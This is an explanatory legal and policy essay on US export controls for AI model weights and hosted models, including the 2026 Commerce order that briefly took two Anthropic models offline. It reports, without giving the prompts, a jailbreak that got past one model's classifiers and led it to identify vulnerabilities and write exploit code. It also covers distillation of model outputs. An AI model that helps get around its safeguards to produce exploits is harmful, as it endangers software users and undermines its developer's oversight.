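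BIS would presume that it should refuse a licence for companies based outside the listed countries, even for their offices in London or Tokyo. This included companies from unlisted friendly countries, such as Poland, Switzerland, Israel and India. The preamble is inconsistent, because one passage extends the presumption of denial to every application and another promises a presumption of approval for the listed countries. The regulation itself presumes denial only for companies based outside those countries.

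BIS gave two reasons for being so strict. A single leak could do extreme harm, because a terrorist group that obtained the weights might permanently have access to the model's full abilities. Leaks were also unusually likely, because anyone can store, copy and send weights with ordinary computers.

Export law also treats showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export, known as a "deemed export". This could have required AI companies to get licences for their own foreign researchers, but BIS exempted permanent employees of companies based in the listed countries. It also warned American cloud companies to take care when training a controlled model for a customer whose parent company was based outside those countries. Handing over the weights inside the United States might be lawful, but the customer could then send them to its parent.

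The rule also covered weights that had never been in the United States. If a developer abroad trained a closed model above the threshold on advanced chips subject to US export controls, the weights came under those controls too, even if the developer later trained the model further on other chips. Lawyers call this a foreign direct product rule, because the United States claims authority over a foreign product made with controlled American technology.

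Suppose a French company trained a closed model in Sweden with 3 × 10^26 operations on such chips, and a Brazilian bank wanted its own copy. The company would have needed an American licence to send the weights to Brazil, and BIS would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial. Without a licence, the company could still have sold the bank access to a hosted version, or published the weights for the bank to download.

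### Why BIS exempted open weights

BIS cited NTIA's 2024 report on open models and its own general practice of not controlling published material. It also gave two reasons specific to the models of the time. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the best open-weight models were weaker than the best closed ones. This was partly because their developers had used less computing power and partly because closed developers had better training methods that they kept secret.

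BIS also judged that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks "for now". Small research groups could use open weights to study safety and build defences against cyberattacks. Small companies could bring expertise that the leading AI developers lacked, and BIS gave translation software as an example. Governments and independent researchers could examine the models for dangers. Only the developer, its business partners and anyone who stole them could use closed weights directly, so requiring a licence for closed weights interfered with much less legitimate use.

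The exemption also let BIS avoid a First Amendment dispute over whether it could require permission to publish, although the bureau did not give this as a reason.

### Whether the exemption made sense

Critics of the exemption for published weights can use BIS's own argument against it. The bureau presumed denial because one leak could put copies of a model everywhere, and publishing the weights does this immediately. Under the rule, a developer might have been refused permission to put its weights in a guarded data centre for a Swiss bank, but still been free to publish the same weights online.

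Few companies would have published a leading closed model just to avoid a licence, because that would have meant giving away their most valuable product. The exemption mattered more for developers that wanted to publish anyway. GLM-5.3, the Chinese model that could build working exploits on its own, would have needed no American licence in August 2026, whatever chips Zhipu AI had used to train it.

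Defenders of the exemption reply that controlling public files would not stop anyone from getting them, and that foreign developers would take the customers American developers lost. BIS made part of this argument when it wrote that controls on models behind the frontier would be ineffective because powerful models would continue to be available from foreign sources. Its foreign direct product rule could in theory have covered Chinese open-weight models trained on controlled chips, but American officials could not have stopped people from downloading them from servers in China.

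This reply is strong for models that are already public and for models no more capable than those, but weaker for a model about to be published that is more capable than anything available. Until the model is released, a licence requirement can work on an American developer as well as any other regulation can, and even a short delay could give defenders time to fix software flaws.

How often an American licence requirement would have provided such time depends on who publishes the best open-weight models. By Raschka's measure, the best American open-weight model in 2026 trailed closed models by almost twice as long as the best Chinese one. A requirement that bound only American developers would therefore mostly have delayed models weaker than those already available, which would have done little to reduce marginal risk. It would have mattered if an American company had published a model nearly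 as capable as the best closed ones.

The exemption was therefore reasonable on the facts of January 2025, but BIS's failure to say when it would end is harder to defend. NTIA had recommended comparing evidence about open models with specified thresholds to decide when the government should change its approach. BIS promised to keep monitoring the risks but set no such threshold, and the parts of the rule that adjusted automatically could only loosen it. If a developer had published a model trained with 10^27 operations, the exemption would have covered it, and its release would probably have removed controls on some closed models too. BIS would have had to write a new rule to control the next open model.

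### Rescinded or only unenforced

On May 13, 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The Commerce Department called the policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and told its officials not to enforce it. According to Steptoe, the administration argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations.

BIS published guidance on chips at the same time, but did not replace the weight control. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists three documents. One explained when existing controls could apply to chips used to train AI models, another advised companies how to keep chips from being diverted, and the third warned about using advanced Chinese chips.

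Many people understood the announcement to mean that the rule had been rescinded. Akin Gump's title says that BIS "rescinds" the rule, and Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) uses the same word. One version of the department's press release said that it had "announced" a rescission, and the other said that it had "initiated" one.

The second version was more accurate. An agency normally has to publish a new rule to remove an old one, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that Commerce had not done so. GAO issued this legal decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), on May 12 after a request from Senator Elizabeth Warren. Commerce had told GAO in January that it had only begun the process and that the framework would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until it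 finished. GAO concluded that the rule "remains legally in effect".

GAO also examined Commerce's decision not to enforce the rule. Commerce argued that it was merely telling the public how it would use its discretion. GAO disagreed, because the department had set aside the licensing duties of every exporter without judging individual cases. It held that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress before putting it into effect. GAO did not order Commerce to start enforcing the weight control.

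Entry 4E091, the control on weights, was still in the regulations on August 7, 2026. The official online copy included it that day in the exception for companies from the listed countries (eCFR, *§ 740.27 License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*). BIS had therefore left the control unenforced for more than a year without removing it. This protects exporters less than a repeal would, because officials could resume enforcement without writing a new control.

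A formal rescission might not remove the weight control either. According to the government's spring 2025 regulatory agenda, BIS intended to rescind unspecified "portions" of the framework and replace it with something simpler. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported that BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, but withdrew it about two weeks later.

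## The June 2026 order that took two Claude models offline

The 2025 rule covered transfers of weights and left foreign customers free to use hosted models over the internet. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person could use two of its hosted models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone, and the department withdrew the order after 18 days. No court ruled on the order, so American law remains unsettled on whether giving a foreigner access to a hosted model is an export.

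### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, used smaller AI systems, called classifiers, to check each exchange and block apparent hacking attempts. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of approved organizations for cyber defence.

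Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, reported a "jailbreak", a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Accounts differ on what happened after the government learned of the report. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Sacks's claim that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow technique that was essentially asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. The company said the government had given it only verbal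 evidence of the technique.

A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday, June 12. It required a licence for any export or transfer of either model to a foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use or obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. A customer's lawsuit later alleged that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply or face civil and criminal penalties (TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*).

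Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all users. The UK's AISI, which was evaluating the models at the time, also lost access.

### How access returned

The customer was Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. Legion is American, but some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). On June 23 it asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside, and said it would seek an injunction to suspend enforcement in the meantime. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), Legion argued that the government had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act, which authorizes the EAR, and the International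 Emergency Economic Powers Act, which authorizes many US sanctions.

Three days later Lutnick relaxed the order. His second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), exempted a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place, so for a few days the public could not use it, even though it had more safeguards than Mythos 5, which approved organizations could use. That makes sense if the department cared mainly about who the users were.

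On June 30 Lutnick told Anthropic that neither model needed a licence any longer, and public access to Fable 5 returned on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also interrupted harmless coding work more often. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government tests. Lutnick wrote that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, as Bove (2026) reported in Fortune, but he did not publish a test that the model had passed.

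Legion dropped its suit once access returned. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) quotes one of its lawyers, who said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The dispute ended much like the Dutch one over Fouchier's bird-flu paper, with the permission granted and the legal question unresolved. Even if Legion had continued, the bar on court review that the Ninth Circuit applied to the gun-file rules might have blocked its suit.

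### A licence requirement for one company

Lutnick's first letter was an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for something it could previously export without one. BIS can send such a letter without first publishing a draft rule or inviting comments, and the requirement takes effect at once. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has regularly used these letters to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, often before publishing a broader rule. Lutnick's letter was the first to cover every foreign person in the world.

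Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), allows BIS to require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching a "military-intelligence" user, or serving a military-intelligence purpose, in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this an odd choice, because the letter also covered Canadians and Britons. Lutnick also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

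The government had a partial answer to the first objection. If a provider cannot tell where its users come from, a Chinese intelligence officer can pose as a Canadian customer and easily evade a control limited to China. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave this risk a factual basis, but it found no precedent for basing a worldwide requirement on it. Most online services struggle to verify nationality, so the same reasoning would allow a provision about a few countries' spies to justify worldwide controls on almost any hosted product that spies might want.

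The second ground, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is a better fit for a worldwide control because it authorizes interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, but relying on it raises a procedural problem. Four members of Congress asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that they said § 4817(b)(2)(B) required before it identified the models as an emerging technology (letter published June 18, Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026)). The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, later testified that there had been no interagency review and that "is informed" letters did not need one (S&P Global (2026)). He may be right about letters under § 744.22, but that does not settle what § 4817 requires.

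### Whether a prompt and its answer are an export

Suppose a Legion developer in Canada asks Fable 5 to find a bug in a program that fills in court forms, and Fable 5 sends back a corrected version. The order applies only if the EAR controls Fable 5 and Anthropic has exported it.

The EAR defines "technology" as information required to develop, produce or use some other item. Weights are the part of an AI model that most naturally fits this definition, and BIS had listed them in 2025 under entry 4E091, which it was not enforcing. Lutnick treated the whole model as the controlled item instead of relying on that entry. Mayer Brown believed Commerce had never done this before. Lutnick also did not identify what other item the model was required to develop, produce or use.

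Even if the model is controlled technology, the developer in Canada never receives it. An ordinary export means sending or taking an item out of the country. Only the prompt and the answer travel between the developer and the server, while the weights, architecture and source code stay where they were.

The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, under the deemed export rule. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access is not a release because it does not reveal the underlying technology. Chatting with Fable 5 reveals no more about its weights to a user in the United States than to a user abroad.

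Anthropic's foreign engineers are in a different position if they work with the weights directly, and Harvard Law Review thought that such access probably is a release. The order therefore had its strongest legal basis when applied to these engineers, but applying it to them also did the most to slow a repair. Rozenshtein pointed out that a control on weights could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

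BIS's past treatment of cloud computing also counts against the order. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that using software remotely is not an export if the provider does not transfer the software's technology or source code. Companies have relied on those opinions for years, and BIS still had them on its website in June 2026. In January, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access to items that the EAR covers, so the House evidently saw a gap in the law. The pending bill is weaker evidence than the opinions, since legislators sometimes act only to remove a doubt.

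The government's best reply is that access to a model might amount to a slow transfer of the technology, if enough of the model's answers can be used to reproduce much of what it does. In distillation, someone sends a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train a rival. Anthropic has itself accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of extracting its models' abilities this way.

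Harvard Law Review responds with a comparison to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code but not object code, even though a skilled engineer can, with much work, reconstruct something like the source code from object code. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a release of source code, the possibility of distillation should not make a chat a release of weights. The comparison is strongest for users inside the United States, because the exclusion applies only to deemed exports and sending object code abroad can still be an export. For users abroad, the better objection is that the distillation argument is too narrow. It could justify limits on accounts that send millions of suspicious queries, or on named laboratories, but Legion's developers were not trying to copy Fable 5.

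The order's legal basis was therefore weak as applied to ordinary customers. Rozenshtein called the framework "at least facially plausible", but he wrote that before the letter became public and expected much to depend on exactly what Commerce had tried to control.

### Answers as controlled technology

Under a different theory, the model's answers are the export. If an answer contains information required to develop a controlled item, such as software for attacking computers, then sending it to a foreign user transfers technology in the ordinary sense. This theory doesn't stretch the meaning of "release", because the user receives the answer.

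Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* defends this reading of the law. Export rules define controlled information by its content, so a missile-guidance schematic is controlled whether an engineer or a model produced it. The Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading American developers plain questions about items on the Munitions List, without jailbreaks. Every model gave information, in at least one weapon category, that an expert thought the munitions rules would probably control. The testers did not build anything to check the answers, so the result shows that models produce text of a controlled kind, but not that the information is correct.

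Under this theory, the exporter is most plausibly the company that runs the hosted model, because it decides who may use the model and what safeguards apply. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so the company could owe a penalty even if a user had tricked the model. The company would also have to know each user's nationality and location, because the same answer might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, count as a deemed export to a South African in Chicago, and be illegal to send to a Russian in Moscow. Models answer in seconds, whereas an export lawyer can spend hours classifying a single document.

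The EAR's exclusion for published information helps with answers that repeat information already on public websites. It does not clearly cover an answer in which a model combines scattered facts into something new, and a private reply to one user is not a publication. The exclusion also seems unlikely to cover the models themselves, although Harvard Law Review suggested that it might give Anthropic a "plausible out" if they count as widely disseminated software. Under the EAR, software is published when people can obtain a copy and pass it on, which none of the millions of people who could use Fable 5 were able to do.

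Cybersecurity answers are a further complication because the US export control on hacking tools exempts vulnerability disclosure. A model's explanation of a bug might qualify for the exemption if the user maintains the software but not if the user plans to attack it, even though both may type the same prompt.

The theory does not fit Lutnick's order. He named two models rather than a class of answers, and he identified no controlled item that the answers would help to develop. Most of what Fable 5 produced, including a corrected court form, had nothing to do with weapons or hacking. To justify blocking all of it, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate the dangerous answers from the rest. The two sides disagreed about that. The theory would support a narrower order, perhaps one requiring a licence to provide working exploits to unverified foreign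 users.

Treasury's sanctions rules already restrict some cloud services to Russia, which suggests the government could have used a different statute. But the emergency-powers act that authorizes those sanctions bars controls on "informational materials", and Legion argued in its complaint that Fable 5 and its answers qualified.

### Why the order would have failed against published weights

Commerce stopped worldwide use of Fable 5 within hours by writing to one company. If Anthropic had posted the model's weights on June 9, by June 12 people in many countries would have had copies that no letter to the company could disable. There would also have been no list of users from which to exempt trusted partners, because nobody would have needed Anthropic's permission to run the model.

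The letter would also have had no legal effect on the published files. Section 744.22(b) applies only to items subject to the EAR, and the exclusion for published material takes openly posted weights outside the EAR. Treating answers as exports would not help either, because when someone in Brazil runs downloaded weights on a computer there, no one in the United States sends the answer.

BIS could perhaps send an "is informed" letter to an American developer that had announced an open release but not yet made it, because the weights would still be unpublished technology. But the letter would forbid publication itself, in private and on the decision of a single department, so it would face the strongest First Amendment objections to prior restraint. The Anthropic order largely avoided that problem because it restricted a commercial service.

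Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, sees the episode as part of a shift from controlling things, such as weights and chips, to controlling who may use a capability and for what purpose. This approach depends on a provider that controls users' access to the model, so it gives governments more power over hosted models and almost none over open ones.

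### GLM-5.2 the next day

On June 13 Zhipu AI released the weights of GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute them. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) call this "the market's reply" to the order. They also report that Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model a day later, and that the Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised its own as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". They argue that the US government led foreign customers to see dependence on American AI as a risk and pushed them towards open weights.

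The order cannot have caused Zhipu AI to build GLM-5.2, because Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 a.m. Beijing time on June 13 and training a large model takes far longer than a day. The order may have affected the timing of the announcement, and it certainly suited the marketing. Sakana's slogan is evidence that sellers expected customers to worry about losing access, but it isn't evidence that many customers switched.

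Their worry was reasonable. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to search their internal tools, sales platforms and automated agents for anything that called either model, directly or through another supplier. A company running GLM-5.2 on its own machines would not have needed to do this, because no government could have switched off its copy.

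The release is weaker evidence on whether the order was futile, because GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models in AISI's cyber tests and could not replace Mythos 5 for an attacker who lost access to it. Anthropic's tests are more relevant to the reported jailbreak. Every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5. If that is right, blocking Fable 5 did not deny attackers anything the Amazon researchers had obtained. The government could still fear that a second jailbreak would reveal much more of Mythos 5's ability, since Anthropic itself expected someone to eventually find one that worked broadly.

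### Speed without a standard

The argument for acting before writing a public rule is that some harm cannot be undone. As Hoefer (2026) puts it in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, "you can't un-export a capability once it has proliferated". A public rule takes months, and by then criminals could have shared a jailbreak, broken into networks or gathered enough answers to train a copy. Officials also knew they could reverse the order if it proved mistaken, and they later did. A China-linked group had also reportedly gained access to Mythos, although Hoefer notes that the report came from a single source and that Anthropic said the government had never raised it.

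This argument applies much less to a hosted model than to published weights, because waiting a few days for written evidence would not have put Fable 5 permanently beyond Anthropic's control.

Hoefer distinguishes two standards that the government might have been applying. Under an incremental-risk standard, officials would restrict a model only for the marginal risk it added. Under a capability-based standard, they could restrict a model for having a dangerous ability, even if that ability was already available elsewhere. Anthropic appealed to the first standard in its defence. The second is easier to administer, because officials do not need to know what every other model can do, but it could cover nearly every advanced model. Lutnick did not say which he had used. CAISI already tests new models, but there is no published rule linking particular results to particular restrictions.

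The lack of a standard made it harder to rule out that the department was punishing Anthropic. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after a dispute over military uses of Claude, and Anthropic was challenging that decision in court. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. These facts don't prove that the order was a punishment, but a published threshold would have let outsiders check whether the department was treating Anthropic like any other company.

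The four members of Congress asked what evidence would persuade the department to lift the requirement, who would decide and how long it would take. Lutnick's letter set no fixed deadline and did not provide for a prompt court ruling. *Freedman v. Maryland* required both safeguards for film censorship, but no court has held that they apply to a hosted model.

Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Mayer Brown suggested a smaller step under existing law, in which BIS would define the worrying technical features and list them publicly in its temporary category for new technologies. Such a rule would apply to every American developer and still allow a quick response. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*,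 similarly criticized the lack of any proportionate remedy short of emergency controls and private pressure.

Kessler told Congress in July that he expected more rules on the release of advanced models but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". He pointed to a June 2 executive order that invites developers to voluntarily show the government new models up to 30 days before release. When asked what would happen if the next company declined, he said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". An American company that hosts its model has good reason to take that warning seriously, but a foreign developer that publishes its weights has little.

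## Chinese open-weight models, US restrictions and China's export list

By late 2026 the most capable open-weight models came from Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI and Alibaba. An American rule requiring a certificate or licence before release would not stop these companies, because they train and publish their models in China. US officials therefore considered measures aimed mainly at suppliers who sell chips to Chinese developers and at Americans who use Chinese models. China can regulate the developers directly, and in October it proposed its own export controls on AI.

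### The July dispute over a ban

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. On July 22 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of training K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable, a practice called distillation. He also alleged that Moonshot had used restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the same day that sanctions and the Entity List, a Commerce Department blacklist, were "on the table" for Chinese companies whose distillation amounted to theft.

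ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* reports that Moonshot had already denied distillation and that several AI researchers doubted the company had had enough time to do it. The public had been able to use Fable 5 for only about 18 days before K3's launch: three in June, before the Commerce Department's order took it offline, and 15 in July.

American companies that build on Chinese models feared a ban. On July 22 nearly 200 start-ups asked the administration not to impose one, arguing that it would raise small companies' costs and entrench a few American providers. Two days later Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, shared a letter called "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Its first 25 signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face and Mozilla. OpenAI and Google joined within about a day, and by July 28 the letter had 77 signatories.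 Anthropic and Amazon did not sign.

The letter asked the US government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models, give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, and deal with unlawful distillation through targeted rules. It argued that open weights increase competition and give defenders the same kind of tools as attackers. Many signatories had a commercial interest. Nvidia sells the hardware needed to run downloaded models, and Meta publishes weights. OpenAI's signature is harder to explain that way because the company mainly sells hosted models.

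Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on July 27 that the company had never advocated a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models*, 2026), but disputed the claim that openness reliably helps defenders more than attackers. Instead of a ban, he proposed tighter export controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

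Advocates of open weights already had a counterexample to the security argument. When Hugging Face was breached that month, it used a Chinese open-weight model to process the evidence because leading American hosted models refused to. The case shows that defenders sometimes need a model whose refusals they control, but not that they gain more from open weights than attackers do.

Amodei's third measure also raises the question of what happens to an open-weight model that fails its test. The developer of a hosted model can add filters and try again, but users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards. An essay in Tech Policy Press argues that mandatory reviews will have no force unless the government bans the models that fail. It also quotes the reporter Tony Peng's objection that people share weights worldwide within minutes, so a US ban would stop only legitimate American companies and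 researchers. Anthropic can oppose a general ban and still support tests, but a test with consequences would probably amount to a ban on dangerous open-weight models.

### What the Entity List can stop

The Entity List names foreign organizations to which nobody may send items subject to the EAR without a licence. An American chipmaker needs a licence to sell to a listed company, as does a foreign distributor reselling the chips or an engineer sending the company unpublished technical information covered by the EAR. The list restricts what a company receives, so it does not forbid Americans from downloading the company's models.

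Zhipu AI has been on the list since January 2025, yet Americans could download GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which it released in 2026. An American who improves one of those models and posts the result for anyone to use does not need a licence either, because the EAR excludes published technology and software. News reports have sometimes been unclear about this. SiliconANGLE, citing Axios, reported that the Commerce Department had considered listing several Chinese AI laboratories in 2025, and added that this would effectively have banned American companies from using their models without a licence.

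According to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026), it seemed certain in July that the administration would list more Chinese technology companies. Listing Moonshot would make it harder for the company to buy chips for its next model but would not affect copies of Kimi K3.

### What sanctions can stop

Treasury's strongest sanctions freeze a company's property in the United States and forbid Americans from dealing with the company. They could stop an American business from paying for Moonshot's hosted service or from signing the separate agreement that Kimi K3's licence requires from high-revenue companies that want to sell access to the model.

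Many American users have no such dealings. Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on an American provider's servers, and one assistant there handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports a congressional finding that neither Airbnb nor the delivery company DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one. If Treasury sanctioned Alibaba, it would have no payment from Airbnb to block.

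The government might argue that running the file is itself a dealing with the developer, because the user relies on a licence from the developer, who owns the copyright. That argument is stronger for Kimi K3, whose licence imposes continuing conditions on large users, than for GLM-5.2, whose MIT licence requires little more than a copyright notice.

Either way, the government would have to overcome a provision of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act that bars even indirect regulation of the import or export of "informational materials". Congress added this provision in 1988 and made clear in 1994 that it applies regardless of format. Its non-exhaustive list of examples includes publications, films, compact disks and artworks. In 2020 two federal trial judges blocked Commerce Department restrictions on TikTok partly because of this provision, since the app carries videos, photographs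 and other material across borders.

No court appears to have decided whether model weights qualify. A developer could point out that weights on a public download page are a finished digital file, and that Congress told the government to ignore the format. The government could answer that people run weights instead of reading or watching them. That difference is also the main weakness of the free-speech argument for weights. Payments for hosting or technical support would be easier to restrict than the file, although a developer could use the word "indirectly" to challenge those restrictions too. Congress could avoid the question by passing a separate law, as it did for TikTok in 2024, and the First Amendment would then be the main constraint.

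In October, the State Department did sanction five Chinese companies connected to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury had convicted of stealing AI trade secrets, according to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex* (2026). The stated ground was theft by or for the benefit of a company that Ding had founded, and none of the five was sanctioned for publishing weights.

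### Bans on using Chinese models

A government that cannot stop a foreign developer from publishing a model can still forbid some domestic users to run it. On October 20 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published an order telling federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and remove those they had. The order rests on a 2018 law about the security of federal supply chains (Bot Mutiny, *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI*, 2026). The order also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", but it excludes national security systems, and agencies can request exceptions. Private computers and personal use are unaffected (Udinmwen, *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, 2026). China's commerce ministry called the move discriminatory and an abuse of the idea of national security (Xinhua, *China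 firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026).

Two House committee chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, want to go further and have recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, 2026). The bans would apply to government contractors and companies such as power or water suppliers, but not to the public or most businesses. On November 20, the chairs' committees, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models.

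The chairs mainly compare Chinese models with telephone equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about the companies in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying the equipment because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairs fear that Chinese models will become equally entrenched, and that their developers will then charge more or Beijing will restrict access.

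The comparison works better for hosted services and future versions than for weights a company already has. Huawei could stop supplying parts and updates, but Alibaba cannot switch off Airbnb's copy of Qwen. An American company that lost access to new Chinese versions could keep running the old one while it looked for a replacement. The company would still depend on a model whose training it had not seen, and the House report warns that such models can behave differently in ways ordinary tests may miss.

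Removing models from a network is also harder than removing equipment, because a developer can alter and rename a model and build it into another product. For example, an agency might buy a help-desk tool from an Ohio company that built it on a volunteer's fine-tuned version of DeepSeek's weights. The DHS order appears to cover the tool, but the agency and the company may have no way of knowing that. A bill from June 2025 would have created a public list of AI systems from foreign adversaries and barred federal agencies from using them, with exceptions for purposes such as research and counterterrorism (The Washington Times (2025)). A list of names would miss renamed derivatives unless suppliers had to disclose what their products were built on.

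| Measure | What it forbids | Whom it binds | Effect on copies already downloaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Sending the company items subject to the EAR without a licence | Suppliers of those items, in any country | None |
| Treasury sanctions | Dealing with the company or its property | Mainly Americans | Uncertain, and probably small |
| DeepSeek order | Buying DeepSeek products or keeping them on agency systems | Federal civilian agencies | Agencies must remove them |
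| House chairs' proposed bans | Using Chinese models in federal contract work or sensitive infrastructure | Contractors and infrastructure operators | They must stop using them for that work |

A broader ban on private use would be difficult to enforce. When the Commerce Department banned the Russian company Kaspersky in 2024 from selling its antivirus software in the United States and from updating existing copies, it did not penalize people who kept using them. The ban still gave customers a reason to switch, because antivirus software becomes much less useful without updates. A similar ban on model weights would give users less reason to switch, because downloaded weights keep working equally well without updates.

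Bans on use protect the organizations that obey them from hidden flaws and dependence on a foreign supplier, but they don't stop criminals from downloading the same weights. The House report cites breaches at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese AI hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Removing DeepSeek from every bank's computers would not have prevented those attacks. The report also warns about GLM-5.3's ability to build exploits, which a procurement ban would not keep attackers from using either.

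Congress is also considering ways to make Chinese models less attractive. A bill that advanced in September would promote American open-source models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The House report's first group of recommendations, "Build the American Alternative", has a similar aim. Promoting American models could reduce dependence on China without restricting anyone. But to match the abilities of Chinese models, American companies would have to publish the weights of more capable models than they do now, and criminals could use those too.

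### Where export controls still work

Khawam claims that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Testing that claim means checking, at each stage a Chinese model passes through, whether anyone subject to American export law controls something the developer or user needs.

The first stage is training, which requires advanced chips. Chinese companies that cannot import the best chips can rent them in other countries, as Kratsios accused Moonshot of doing. In November, BIS issued a rule against this, which took effect on November 19. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to subsidiaries of such companies. The rule also requires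 licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the customer is a qualifying American company.

BIS (2026) described the rule as a way to stop companies from using remote computing to get around limits on physical shipments. The rule has a firmer legal basis than the June order against Anthropic. BIS attached the condition to the chips, which are physically shipped, so it did not have to argue that using a remote computer is an export.

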